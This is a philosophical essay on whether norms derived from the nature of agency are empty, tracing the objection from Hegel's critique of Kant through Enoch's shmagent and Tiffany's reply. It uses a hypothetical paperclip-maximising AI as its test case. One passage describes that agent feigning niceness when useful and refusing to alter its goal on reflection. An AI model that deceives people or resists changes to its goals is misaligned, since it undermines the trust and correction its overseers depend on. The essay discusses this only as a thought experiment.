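# The emptiness objection to deriving substantive aims from the nature of agency

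## What does it mean to derive aims from the nature of agency, and when is such a derivation empty?

Constitutivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which the nature of agency explains at least some of the norms and reasons that apply to agents. On these views, anything that acts has certain aims, or is subject to certain standards, simply because it acts, regardless of what else it wants. Proposed aims and standards include unity, autonomy and being intelligible to oneself. Most constitutivists derive further requirements from the one they favour, and a few think that much of ordinary morality follows.

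The emptiness objection, a long-standing reply to this program, is that any standard that applies to every agent is too weak to rule out any particular final goal. A saint can be unified and intelligible to himself, but so can a miser and, perhaps, something that cares only about paperclips. Whether the objection succeeds depends on the details of each derivation, so it helps to start with one that plainly works.

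### An aim that comes with the activity

Paul Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, uses chess as an example, pointing out that a chess player has to aim at checkmate, or at least at a draw. Someone who makes legal moves but doesn't try to checkmate the other king isn't playing chess. The aim also sets a standard for judging moves. A player has a reason to move her rook if doing so brings checkmate closer, and a reason not to if it would lose her the game. Nobody has to establish first that checkmate is independently worthwhile.

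Players also have other aims. A player who sees a mate in two may pass it up to try a new strategy, and she is still playing chess. Katsafanas treats playing to lose as a more complex version of the game, in which a further aim overrides the one that belongs to chess. This reply is a little convenient, since it offers a way to reclassify almost any counterexample, but that is not a serious problem for a game with written rules.

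Generalised, the idea is that of a constitutive aim. An activity has G as its constitutive aim when two things are true:

- every instance of the activity aims at G, and
- aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of that activity.

The second condition matters because all actions can share a feature that isn't what makes them actions. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, gives the example of using energy. Every action uses energy, but that isn't what makes it an action, and hardly anyone acts in order to use energy.

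Constitutivists need one more principle, which Katsafanas calls Success, to get from an aim to a reason: if something aims at G, then G is a standard of success for it and provides reasons for action. A constitutive aim thus sets a constitutive standard, one that applies to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. Kantian constitutivists usually argue directly that action involves commitment to some principle, without first appealing to an aim.

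The hard part is then to show that action as such resembles chess. Taking a nap, robbing a shop and writing a philosophy paper have no obvious goal in common. Huddleston grants that actions have aims but doubts that they all share one. On his own rough account, action is purposive behaviour directed at some goal or other, which guides the agent and which the agent in some way represents to itself. This account is thin and includes no goal that all actions share.

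He also doubts that chess supports the constitutivist's order of explanation, in which the aim explains the standard of success. The conventional rules fix what counts as winning, and players aim at it because of the rules. People did not first want to trap each other's kings and then discover a standard of success in that wish. If that is right, the standard explains the aim in chess, and the content of good chess comes from rules that people invented and agreed on. Action has no rule book, so a constitutivist has to find the content of good action somewhere else.

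### What constitutivists hope to gain

Katsafanas describes a case that shows the attraction of deriving aims from agency. Allen has every motive to murder his uncle. He wants revenge and the inheritance, feels no compunction, and is confident that nobody will catch him. Most people still think he has a reason not to do it. But if reasons come from an agent's motives, it is hard to say what that reason could be. If they don't, there must be facts in the world that call for certain actions from everyone, whatever their motives. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought such facts would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

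Constitutivists try to go between these positions. Allen's reason depends on an aim of his own, so it needs no free-standing moral facts. But it is an aim that he cannot lack while he acts at all, so the reason applies to him and to everyone else who acts. (Why anyone should care about being an agent in the first place is a separate challenge, the authority objection.)

Whether this aim gives Allen a reason not to murder his uncle depends on what the aim is. If a well-planned murder would serve it as well as a charitable donation, then Allen has a universal reason for action, but that reason doesn't count against the murder.

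Constitutivists differ in how much they claim to derive from the nature of agency. The least ambitious version that Katsafanas describes yields only the instrumental principle, the requirement to take the necessary and available means to one's ends. Christine Korsgaard, who works in the Kantian tradition, is at the ambitious end and holds that "Enlightenment morality" follows from the nature of action. David Velleman, whose theory makes self-understanding the aim of action, is in between and claims to derive norms that "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

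### Two ways of being empty

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A standard is *formal* if it concerns how an agent's ends, plans and reasons fit together, without naming any end to pursue, such as "Have no plans that defeat each other." A standard is *substantive* if it demands or forbids particular ends, or particular treatment of others, such as "Do not treat cruelty as an end." Constitutivists who want moral results must either derive substantive standards from formal ones or show that agency involves something substantive from the start.

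Philosophers have used "empty" for different complaints. In *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, Freyenhagen separates three claims within a single remark of Hegel's. Two senses of the word are enough for the question of what follows from agency. Let S be any standard that a theory attaches to agency.

- S is *empty as a source* if no final goal follows from it. That is, there is no goal G such that every agent who fully meets S must have G among its final goals.
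- S is *empty as a filter* if it excludes no final goal. That is, for every final goal, some agent with that goal fully meets S.

The word "fully" matters because an agent can act without fully meeting the standard for action, just as a chess player can play without achieving checkmate, as long as she tries to. Katsafanas notes that a constitutivist can say that aiming at G makes something an action and achieving G makes it a good one. The existence of wicked agents is therefore no objection to a theory, since the theorist can reply that they act, but badly. A critic has to show that an agent with a wicked or pointless goal could fully meet the standard, and so act as well as possible by that standard.

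A standard can be empty as a source of goals but not as a filter on them, or the reverse. A standard that forbade pursuing other people's pain for its own sake would exclude a goal without supplying one. Now suppose that a standard required only that every agent care, for its own sake, about knowing its own past. A stamp collector and a torturer could both meet it by adding that goal to the ones they already had, so the standard would supply a final goal but exclude none. Much of the dispute concerns filtering, because many constitutivists don't claim to supply a complete set of ends. In a second survey, Katsafanas (*Constitutivism*) describes his own theory and Velleman's as ruling out some ethical views and recommending others, but not as justifying one unique view.

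A standard can also be quite demanding and still be empty in both senses. The instrumental principle shows how. It is the best candidate for a constitutive standard that anyone has, and Katsafanas derives it in a few lines:

1. To act is to aim at bringing about some end.
2. To aim at bringing about an end is to aim at taking some of the necessary and available means to it.
3. So to act is to aim at taking some of the necessary and available means to one's end.

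If we add Success, it follows that agents have reason to take the means to their ends. This restricts conduct a great deal. For example, an agent who wants to cross the Atlantic but refuses to board any ship or plane fails to do what they have reason to do. But the derivation never specifies which ends to have, so its conclusion applies equally to whatever ends an agent has.

Some philosophers prefer to state the principle as a rational requirement either to give up an end or to take the necessary means to it. Katsafanas introduces this version to deal with terrorism. It no longer follows that a terrorist ought to plant the bomb, since he could give up his aim instead. But the principle still doesn't rule out his aim, because he meets the requirement equally well by planting the bomb.

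Similarly, a requirement on combinations of ends can rule out a pair of ends without ruling out either one. Suppose agents must not hold ends that they know they can't achieve together. A woman who intends to spend all of July in Lisbon and all of July in Oslo violates this requirement, though either plan is fine by itself. This is easy to overlook when the requirement is more complicated. If a theory shows that an agent can't have two goals together, it hasn't yet shown which one the agent should give up.

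A purely formal standard does exclude contradictory goals. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, mentions the goal of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. No agent can take effective steps towards that, and a requirement of coherence presumably excludes it. But a constitutivist who could exclude only contradictory goals would have shown very little, so "every final goal" in the definition of filtering is best read as every goal that an agent could coherently pursue.

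### Where the content enters

Most derivations that matter are less tidy than this, because they do end in a substantive conclusion. Suppose that a man enjoys humiliating his colleagues and pursues it for its own sake. The requirement to have jointly attainable ends doesn't rule this out. Now add that he also wants his colleagues' friendship and knows he can't have both. He has to give up one of them, but it could be the friendship. The requirement rules out the humiliation only if we also assume that he keeps his wish for friendship.

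We should therefore ask where the extra premises in any such argument come from. If they describe this man's psychology, the conclusion holds for him and for people like him. Premises about human nature would extend the conclusion to other humans, but no further. A moral premise, such as that friendship is worth more than the pleasures of humiliation, might extend it to everybody, but would bring back the independent moral facts that constitutivists hoped to do without. Constitutivists need a premise that is true of anything that acts, and they have to argue for it without assuming the conclusion.

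Katsafanas illustrates the danger with driving. If the constitutive aim of driving is to operate a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, then every driver has a reason to stop at red lights. This derivation is valid but worthless, because the definition already includes obeying the laws. People can also drive without aiming to obey them. On the more plausible account, driving is just operating a vehicle, and it does not follow that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights.

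He thinks that the same pressure affects theories of action. According to a summary of Katsafanas (2013), *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, the account of action must be minimal enough to be plausible on its own but substantial enough to yield robust norms. Constitutivists are drawn to a thin account when they argue that everyone who acts falls under it and to a rich one when they derive reasons from it, so they are tempted to switch partway through the argument. A rich account may still be legitimate if a philosopher has good arguments for it. But the derived reasons then depend on those arguments, so a critic should examine them first.

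### The paperclip agent

We can test every theory against one difficult case, the paperclip agent. Its beliefs are true. It makes long-range plans and revises them when circumstances change. It has a model of itself, including its goal and what it is likely to do next. It can explain what it is doing and why, and it reviews and corrects its conduct. Its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, and it values everything else, including itself, only as a means. It looks after its own survival and its powers of reasoning as long as they lead to more paperclips, and it would turn its own body into wire if that were the best use for it.

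The paperclip example comes from writing about artificial intelligence. In March 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned an intelligence devoted to manufacturing paperclips on a mailing list. Later that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence with this as its "sole goal" in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Paperclips suited the purpose because they carry little emotional load, according to the reference page *Paperclip Maximizer*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom stated the general claim behind the example as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The philosophical question doesn't require the agent to be a machine or to be dangerous.

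An agent that ultimately wants only paperclips does have to be competent. Yudkowsky points out that such an agent would do scientific research without valuing curiosity for its own sake, since it would see which discoveries lead to more paperclips. It would also pretend to be nice when that helped. Thinking about its goal wouldn't automatically weaken its commitment to that goal, either. Bostrom argues that an agent with top goal X, considering whether to turn itself into something that wants Y, will normally see that the change makes X less likely, and so will decline. That is a good argument about what the agent would do if it judges its options by X, but it leaves open whether reflection also subjects the agent to some other standard, as constitutivists claim.

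Describing an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips doesn't prove that such an agent is possible. A constitutivist might show that nothing can explain and review its own conduct unless it values doing so for its own sake, in which case such an agent is impossible. But showing that every action has a constitutive aim would not be enough, because a constitutive aim needn't be a final goal. For example, a chess professional who plays only for the prize money still aims at checkmate.

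If an agent whose only final goal is making paperclips fully meets a standard, that standard requires no other final goal. If an agent whose only final goal is making staples also fully meets it, the standard requires no particular final goal and is empty as a source. Whether it is also empty as a filter depends on whether the same reasoning applies to every other goal. If the paperclip agent falls short, the standard may rule out pursuing paperclips for their own sake, or it may only require another goal as well. In the second case, an agent that loved paperclips and also cared about its neighbours might pass.

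## What did Hegel object to in Kant, and can Kantians answer him?

The emptiness objection is older than constitutivism. Its first target was Immanuel Kant, whose ethics many constitutivists take as their model. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that moral laws must hold for every rational being, so philosophers have to derive them from "the universal concept of a rational being in general". He thought we need facts about human beings only when we apply the laws.

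Kant wasn't quite a constitutivist. He thought that the requirement to take the means to one's ends follows from what it is to will an end. But he said that the concept of a rational being's will does not contain the moral requirement, and he left the question of how that requirement can bind anyone to the last part of the *Groundwork*. Still, anyone who hopes to derive moral content from the form of willing has to deal with the criticisms Kant faced.

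### The formula of universal law

A hypothetical imperative is an instruction for people who have a certain aim. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth insofar as each serves its aim perfectly. A moral imperative has to be categorical, meaning it applies whatever a person's aims are.

Kant thinks we can work out what a categorical imperative requires just from the concept of one:

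1. A categorical imperative contains a law and the requirement that a person's maxim conform to it. (A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, stating what she does and for what end.)
2. No condition limits this law, since it applies regardless of anyone's aims.
3. So the maxim has nothing to conform to except the universality of law as such.

Kant concludes that people should act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. This is the formula of universal law, his first statement of the categorical imperative. Step 2 removes every particular aim, which allows the principle to apply to everyone but also leads critics to suspect that it has no content.

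We apply Kant's formula by imagining that everyone acts on the maxim as if by a law of nature. A maxim can fail this test in two ways.

The first is a *contradiction in conception*, where we can't think of the maxim as a universal law. A man who needs money plans to borrow it by promising repayment, though he knows he will never repay. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so both the man's promise and his purpose in making it would be impossible. Freyenhagen notes that Kantians disagree about what the contradiction is. Some think that promising couldn't exist in such a world, so the description of the world contradicts itself. Others, including Korsgaard, think that the man's plan would no longer get him what he wants.

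The second is a *contradiction in willing*, where the law is conceivable but nobody could rationally will it. Kant's example is a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. Kant admits that humanity could survive under this law, and might even do better than it does now, when people talk about sympathy and then cheat each other. But the man can't rationally will the law, because he will sometimes need help himself and the law would leave him no hope of getting it.

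This second test depends on what the person wants, since someone who never needed help could apparently will the law without any conflict. It also depends on what "can will" means. Freyenhagen points out that desperate or fanatical people can actually will almost anything, so Kant must mean what a fully rational being could agree to. Freyenhagen adds that such a being acts on what pure practical reason requires and not on self-interest. That makes the test much more demanding, but a critic can fairly ask whether "fully rational" already includes the moral content.

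### From Pistorius to Hegel

Hermann Andreas Pistorius reviewed the *Groundwork* in 1786 and objected that the categorical imperative needs a prior conception of the good. According to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), Kant's explicit answer in the *Critique of Practical Reason* just repeats that the right comes before the good. The chapter finds a better answer in Kant's claim that humanity is an end in itself, together with his account of the highest good as the complete object of morality.

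G. W. F. Hegel made the same charge in an 1802 essay on natural law and returned to it for the rest of his career. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he argued that a test of consistency is a tautology, so that "one content is just as acceptable to it as its opposite". For example, he argued that a world without property is as consistent as a world with it.

This sounds like a misreading of Kant, because Kant looks for a contradiction between a maxim and its universal version, not within the maxim. Ganzinger (2024) defends Hegel in *Moral Law, Conscience and Reconciliation*. He points out that Hegel does find a contradiction in the absence of property once we add a purpose. If people want to provide for their needs over a whole lifetime, a rule that anyone may take anything will defeat that purpose. On Ganzinger's reading, Hegel therefore accepts that the conception test can rule out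 actions whose means would thwart their end, but objects that the test does not assess the end itself. Constitutivists face a very similar charge.

The best-known version comes from 1821. Hegel, in *Philosophy of Right*, first praises Kant for basing duty on the will's power to determine itself. He then says that anyone who stops there reduces this achievement to "an empty formalism". These are the three claims that Freyenhagen finds in the passage:

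- **No derivation.** Nobody can derive a set of duties from the bare idea of doing one's duty for its own sake.
- **No criterion.** If someone proposes a duty on other grounds, the demand for consistency can't settle whether it really is one.
- **False positives.** Immoral maxims can pass the test.

The first objection is roughly that Kant's principle is empty as a source, though of duties rather than final goals. The other two concern the principle as a filter. They are weaker than the claim that it excludes nothing, since a test can pass some immoral maxims and still reject others.

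Many Kantians accept the first claim. Kant himself says that applying morality to human beings requires knowledge of them, so he never meant to derive specific duties from the idea of duty alone. Robert Stern thinks the dispute should move past the charge of emptiness. On his reading, Kant was a moral realist who took our duties as given and offered the categorical imperative as a guard against our habit of explaining them away when they become inconvenient. Kant and Hegel would then agree that duties don't follow from the form of willing. This reading may well be historically accurate, but it doesn't help constitutivists, who want to avoid taking duties as given.

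Some recent scholars object instead that most commentators take Hegel's remark out of context. In their view, he was criticising purely formal thinking in both logic and ethics, and his attack on Kant was part of that larger criticism. *Metaphysics and Morality in Kant and Hegel* similarly argues that it is unfair to Hegel to read him as complaining only about a consequence of Kant's search for an a priori foundation. If these readers are right, showing that the universal law test gives results would not be enough to answer Hegel. But the narrower objection can still be judged separately from whatever else he had in mind, and Freyenhagen deliberately treats it that way.

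### The missing deposit

Both sides argue about a case from the *Critique of Practical Reason*. A man is holding money that someone left with him for safekeeping, and the owner has died without leaving a record of it. The man's maxim is to increase his wealth by every safe means. Kant says that people could not all keep deposits that nobody can prove, because then "there would be no deposits at all".

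Hegel agrees that there would be no deposits, but asks what is wrong with that. He says that the absence of property involves no more contradiction than the death of the whole human race, and that theft contradicts something only if we have already assumed that property ought to exist. In his words, "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something", and he thinks Kant has supplied nothing for the maxim to contradict.

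Kantians have a good reply, which Freyenhagen sets out. They don't have to show that property is a good thing, because the cheat has already supplied what his maxim contradicts. He can profit only because people leave deposits with each other, so his plan relies on the institution. If everyone adopted his maxim, the institution wouldn't exist. Hegel is right that a world without deposits is perfectly consistent, but the man's plan can't work in that world. (We do have to imagine that the law has always held. Now that he has the money, he doesn't need anyone to make another deposit.)

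I̶n̶This reply seems to me to succeed against Hegel's example, but it succeeds by saying very little about property.

The argument condemns people who exploit a practice while counting on others to keep it going. Suppose instead that the man burned the money because he wanted to end private property. The argument wouldn't condemn him, because he wouldn't be relying on the institution, and if everyone did the same he would get what he wanted.

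The argument also counts some permissible acts as wrong. Until well into the 1950s, laws in many southern American states barred black passengers from the front seats of buses. Suppose that Rosa Parks's maxim was always to sit in the front when she took the bus. A bus has only so many front seats, so we can't conceive of a world in which everyone does this, and her maxim fails. Freyenhagen uses this case to show that not every refusal to comply with an institution is wrong. The case also shows that "empty" isn't quite the right word for the test, since the test does exclude a maxim here, though only because of the number of seats.

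### How to describe a maxim

The obvious Kantian response is that this wasn't really Parks's maxim. She was resisting an unjust institution by permissible means, and everyone could do that. But if we can rescue a good action by redescribing it, we can presumably rescue a bad one too. Hegel saw this in the *Phenomenology*. The man with the deposit can stop regarding it as someone else's property, and then he can keep it without contradiction. Changing his view of who owns it isn't contradictory either, since people do that whenever they give something away.

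Kantians therefore have to say which descriptions of an action are allowed in the test. If any description is allowed, any action can pass, but if only some are, the rule for choosing them may contain the moral content that the test was meant to provide.

Freyenhagen illustrates the problem with a footballer he calls "Eric Cantona", who kicks an opposing fan for insulting him. His maxim could mention his nationality, his club and shirt number, the fan's name, the stadium and the date, and describe the fan as the matter at a certain point in space. At most one person could ever act on this maxim, and only once. No institution would collapse if it were a universal law, so it seems to pass Kant's test.

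The usual reply is that people can't test just any sentence they like. The test is for someone who wants to know whether she may do what she is about to do, so the maxim has to meet three conditions:

- It must make sense as a plan, with suitable means to its end.
- It must describe a type of action and not a single event.
- She must sincerely believe that it is the principle she is acting on.

Requiring sincerity rules out most of the doctored maxims without any moral premise, which makes this reply attractive. Cantona would surely not have held back if he had learned that he wasn't French, or that it was the 26th of January and not the 25th, so those details were never part of his maxim. Kantians present the three conditions as constitutive of testing one's own maxim, much as aiming at checkmate is constitutive of chess.

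Requiring that the maxim be sincerely held doesn't remove all the counterexamples, however. If someone sincerely held the absurdly specific maxim, it would still pass the test, and kicking the fan would still be wrong. Parks could sincerely have made it her principle to sit in the front, and that maxim fails. The broader maxim of resisting injustice by permissible means passes, but she also needs to know whether sitting in the front is permissible.

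Barbara Herman, a leading Kantian, accepts that before people can judge their maxims, they must learn what she calls rules of moral salience, which pick out the features of a situation that raise a moral question. Someone with no idea that deception matters would probably not mention it in her maxim. Herman thinks that any system for judging maxims would have trouble with morally ignorant agents, and that losing a simple technique is acceptable if the procedure works.

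This is a sensible view of moral education, but Kantians who adopt it concede a lot. If a person already sees what matters in her situation, it isn't obvious why she still needs the test. Freyenhagen mentions those who hid Jews from the Nazis, many of whom simply saw people in danger and helped, and Adolf Eichmann, who quoted the categorical imperative in his own defence. Kantians can answer that Eichmann misapplied it, and that the test still helps when considerations conflict or when we are tempted to make excuses. It is harder for them to answer the point that people in a corrupt society may learn corrupt rules of salience, and so can't rely on the categorical imperative as an independent check on what their society taught them.

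Freyenhagen judges the debate "a split decision points victory for the Hegelians". He thinks the two sides were divided by Kant's confidence that all of us can use our reason unassisted, whatever our upbringing, and that even Kantians seem to have given this up. His verdict is reasonable if the question is whether the formula can guide moral life on its own. But constitutivists could lose that argument and still have something to defend, because they may only need to show that the form of willing excludes some final goals.

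### Paperclips and wire

The paperclip agent would test the maxim "I will turn whatever matter I can into paperclips." If this were a universal law, every agent would turn whatever matter it could into paperclips. That world is horrible but conceivable. It may eventually run out of agents, since they are made of matter too, but the law can hold as long as any agent remains to follow it. The agent's plan would also work better in that world, because everyone else would be making paperclips as well.

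The agent seems to have no trouble willing this law either. Kant's prosperous man couldn't will a world without help because he would need help himself, but the paperclip agent would will a world in which everybody helps it. It wouldn't even object to being melted down if that led to more paperclips.

A Kantian could say that we have described the maxim too narrowly, and that the agent is really acting on the principle "I will use whatever matter I can for whatever I ultimately want." If everyone did that, an agent that wanted staples would try to take the wire, so the paperclip agent could hardly will such a law. We can test this description as we did with Cantona, by asking whether the agent would still go along with the plan if the detail about paperclips were different. It wouldn't, because it has no wish for matter to serve whatever it may come to want. The sincerity condition, which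 helped Kantians with Cantona, therefore favours the narrow description here.

Kantians could also say that no fully rational being would agree to a law under which others may break it up for wire. That may be true in the strong sense of "rational", but then we need an argument that the agent is irrational in that sense, because it hasn't made a mistake about means or contradicted itself.

Now suppose the agent runs short of wire and considers the maxim "I will make a lying promise to get wire." It would promise to pay a supplier next month without intending to. If everyone who wanted wire did this, suppliers would stop believing such promises, and the agent's promise would get it nothing. This maxim fails for the same reason that the maxim of Kant's borrower does. Adding the supplier's name and the day of the week wouldn't save the maxim, because the agent would tell the same lie to another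 supplier on another day.

So the test does restrict the agent, which has to pay for its wire even when a lie would have led to more paperclips. But the agent can keep the same final goal. A charity that made a lying promise to get wire for a playground fence would fail the test in the same way. Whatever the wire is for, the maxim fails because a lying promise depends on trust that would be destroyed if everyone made such promises.

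Ganzinger's account of Hegel helps explain the contrast. He uses Korsgaard's distinction between a maxim of action, which has the form "I will do A in order to achieve P", and a maxim of purpose, which is only "I will achieve P." The conception test can rule out a maxim of action because the universal practice of A may interfere with achieving P, as it does with the lying promise. "I will turn whatever matter I can into paperclips" is much closer to a maxim of purpose, so the test has little basis for rejecting it.

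There are exceptions. Not everyone can own the most paperclips, so a maxim of owning the most might fail the test. But a runner's maxim of winning the race would fail for the same reason, and there is nothing wrong with trying to win a race. As with the bus seats, the test would exclude an end because of scarcity, which doesn't help anyone who wants to exclude bad ends.

### Humanity as an end in itself

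Kant didn't rely on universal law alone. When he set out a system of ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he based most of them on the value of humanity. According to the translator's notes to Kant's *Groundwork*, he derives fifteen of these duties from that value and connects only one, the duty to help others, with universal law.

That one duty does require people to have a particular end. Everyone naturally seeks their own happiness. According to Kant, I can will this as a universal law only if I also accept the happiness of others as a reason for action, so other people's happiness must be among my ends. If the argument works, Hegel was wrong to say that nothing follows from the formula. But it starts from the fact that I seek my own happiness, which Kant thought he could safely assume of every dependent rational being. The paperclip agent is a counterexample. It doesn't seek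 its own happiness, so the argument gives it no reason to promote anyone else's.

The formula of humanity is more ambitious. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means the capacity for rational and autonomous willing, and not membership of a species. His argument, as Freyenhagen reconstructs it, goes like this:

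1. If anything has absolute worth, it is an end for every rational being.
2. The only thing that has absolute worth is a good will.
3. A good will aims at what is moral for moral reasons, and these can't come from inclination, so a good will requires the capacity for autonomy.
4. So the capacity for autonomy is an end for every rational being.
5. Humanity consists in this capacity, so humanity is an end for every rational being.

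The move to step 4 is open to question, because people who never develop a good will also have the capacity. Kant's defenders reply that autonomy is part of a good will, not just a precondition for it. But they still need a further argument to show that the capacity has absolute worth in someone who misuses it.

The second premise matters more for constitutivists. Kant takes it from the opening part of the *Groundwork*, where he starts from ordinary moral thinking. Freyenhagen says that Hegel would presumably grant it for the sake of argument, because he wants to criticise Kant on Kant's own terms. The paperclip agent has no such reason to grant it. It can plan and reflect without supposing that a good will has absolute worth. It may simply want paperclips, without supposing that they have absolute worth either.

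If we do accept the premise, nobody could make the degradation of other people a final goal, and everyone would have to develop their own capacities and respect those of others. Hegelians object that this is still too general, since respect took a different form in twelfth-century Japan than it does in modern Sweden. Kantians reply that these are differences in how to apply one duty, and that without some general duty of this kind we couldn't criticise a society that practised slavery. The Kantians have the better argument on this point, because a requirement can leave many details open and still exclude a great deal.

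Under this requirement, the paperclip agent could still want paperclips for their own sake, but it would also have to value rational beings as ends and stop seeing them as raw material. Kant can therefore answer the charge that his ethics lacks content, but his answer rests on a premise about what is valuable that he did not derive from the nature of agency. Korsgaard later tried to reach the same conclusion by asking what an agent commits itself to when it values anything at all.

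## What do Enoch and Tiffany add to the charge?

Suppose Korsgaard, or somebody else, did show that every agent must respect other rational beings. The paperclip agent could still ask why it should care about being an agent. So any such derivation raises two questions: what follows from the nature of agency (the *content question*), and why any of it should bind anyone (the *authority question*).

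David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) adds a question about authority to the emptiness objection, which is about content. Much of the later debate about constitutivism responds to this paper. In *Why Be an Agent?* (2012), Evan Tiffany connected the two questions, arguing that constitutivists answer both only by changing what they mean by "agency" from one answer to the other.

### The shmagent

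According to Korsgaard, people who don't care about certain principles don't even count as acting. Enoch thinks they can reasonably reply "So what?" He describes a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent that lacks whatever feature is constitutive of agency, and says someone could be perfectly happy to be one. In his chapter in Brady (2011), *New Waves in Metaethics*, he compares this person to someone who enjoys a chess set for its looks. We can tell him not to put the king on a certain square because then he won't be playing chess, but he never cared about playing chess.

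The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that agency has a constitutive aim, which sets a standard.
2. Something could be very like an agent without having that aim.
3. So the standard gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent and not a shmagent.
4. That reason can't come from the standard, because the standard has no authority over her without it.
5. So constitutivism can't be a complete account of where reasons come from.

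Enoch doesn't deny that there is a reason to be an agent. If there is one, the standards of agency could matter the way the rules of chess matter to someone with a good reason to play. But constitutivists hoped to explain reasons without first assuming one.

A constitutivist might say that playing chess gives you some reason to checkmate your opponent, whether or not you have a reason to play. Enoch answers with chess*, an invented game that is just like chess except that you win only by checkmating in an even number of moves. Early in a chess game, you also fit the description of someone playing chess*, but you presumably have no reason to care about winning at chess*. So fitting the description of an activity isn't generally enough to give you a reason to pursue its aim.

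This example only works if you can play chess* without meaning to. A constitutivist can reply that agents already care about the aim of agency, rather than just happening to fit a description. Velleman, for example, thinks that everyone who acts is already trying to make sense of what they do, so no agent is in a position to ask why they should start.

Enoch replies that caring about something doesn't settle whether one should. He describes himself as a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified, yet the national anthem and his country's performance in the Davis Cup move him, and he has tried to stop caring and can't. Telling him that he does care wouldn't help, because he already knows that and still thinks he shouldn't. The example supports his reply well because caring is inescapable for him, yet it still makes sense to ask whether he should care.

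### What Enoch grants

Enoch grants for the sake of argument that action has a constitutive aim, and he doesn't dispute what that aim is. Even if someone proved that every agent must aim never to lie, the shmagent could still say "So what?" Enoch's argument doesn't depend on how much follows from agency, so it would be just as strong if the emptiness objection were completely mistaken.

Enoch has doubts about content, but he keeps them separate from this argument. He hinted at one in a 2006 footnote and developed it in the later chapter. When he plays chess with his daughter, he follows the rules but doesn't care who wins, and sometimes he lets her win. If caring about checkmate is constitutive of chess, he isn't playing chess, which he finds very hard to believe. He connects this with a tension that Katsafanas also describes, that an account of agency must be thin enough to be plausible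 but rich enough to yield norms.

Enoch cites Kieran Setiya for the worry about getting too few norms. Setiya's *Explaining action* (2003) had argued that someone who acts for a reason takes it to explain what she is doing, not to justify it. On Setiya's view, if a woman goes for a walk because the weather is fine, she must believe that this is why she is walking, but she needn't think that fine weather is a good reason to walk. In a 2007 book, he concluded that the standards of practical reason can't come from the nature of action, and that we have to look to an account of good character instead.

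Silverstein (2010), in *The Standards of Practical Reasoning*, objects that Setiya describes the beliefs that accompany an action, while his opponents were interested in the deliberation that precedes it. Deliberation could have its own standards even if action doesn't. He also thinks Setiya doesn't explain why the woman's belief gets her out of the door, when most beliefs about our own behaviour don't move us. Velleman can explain this by adding a drive to understand oneself. But this builds more into agency, so someone has to show that every agent has the drive.

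### Can anyone opt out?

The best-known defence of constitutivism against Enoch is that nobody can really take up the shmagent's position. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) argues that agency differs from chess in two ways.

Agency has the widest jurisdiction of any activity. Playing chess, cooking and running for office are all ways of acting, and people usually exercise their agency when they switch from one of these activities to another.

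Agency is also closed under reflection. A chess player has to step outside the game to decide whether to go on playing, since no move in chess settles the matter. But someone who wonders whether to go on being an agent is still exercising agency when she looks for reasons and weighs them.

Ferrero admits that people can stop being agents, sometimes on purpose, by falling asleep or dying. But a woman deciding whether to take a sleeping pill is looking for a good enough reason to take it, and if she finds one, she still has to act on it by opening the bottle, so she remains an agent until the pill works. The shmagent who argues with philosophers is also still an agent, because arguing is something agents do. Ferrero allows that something utterly indifferent to reasons might produce the same words, but he thinks it would challenge constitutivism no more than a parrot trained to recite them.

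Enoch had foreseen part of this and suggested that a shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero doesn't think the comparison with half-hearted chess helps. A man who goes through the motions of chess at gunpoint isn't really playing, but he is still acting, because pretending to act is itself an action.

In his reply, Enoch describes a philosopher who argues in a paper that philosophers should write only books, because writing papers makes them superficial. This is embarrassing for her, but her arguments might still be good, and anyone who writes papers has to deal with them. Similarly, the shmagent is only a vivid way to present a question that constitutivists should ask themselves, so it doesn't matter whether he could exist or argue consistently.

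Enoch seems to be right that inescapability doesn't justify anything by itself, and Ferrero doesn't really claim that it does. Ferrero says his argument disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. He also accepts that agents can ask whether they have reason to be agents, and he doesn't guarantee that they do.

For the emptiness objection, it matters more that Ferrero defends the inescapability of agency only at the level of the general concept, not for any particular conception of it. The concept covers the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and the practice of asking for and giving reasons. Korsgaard and Velleman offer more specific conceptions, explaining agency in terms of self-constitution and self-understanding respectively. Ferrero sets aside the question of what norms follow from the general concept.

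He even considers a shmagent who means only that he can get along without self-constitution. Ferrero thinks this shmagent rejects Korsgaard's conception of agency but doesn't threaten constitutivism in general. That is true, but a constitutivist who wants moral results needs some conception of agency that supplies them.

### One word for two kinds of agency

Tiffany thinks that Enoch was essentially right but tried to prove too much. Enoch wanted an argument that would work against any account of agency, so constitutivists could answer him by pointing to minimal features of agency that nobody can avoid. Tiffany's shmagent grants that there are such features and asks what follows from them. The argument can be set out in six steps:

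1. When someone asks why the standards of agency should bind her, constitutivists answer that she can't escape being an agent.
2. This is true only of a minimal kind of agency, roughly the kind that she exercises in asking the question.
3. Minimal agency yields no substantive requirements.
4. When constitutivists derive substantive requirements, they start from a richer kind of agency, such as one that includes a commitment to the categorical imperative.
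5. Someone could have minimal agency without the richer kind.
6. So constitutivists haven't shown that the substantive requirements apply to everyone who acts. They seem to have shown it only because they use the word "agency" for both kinds.

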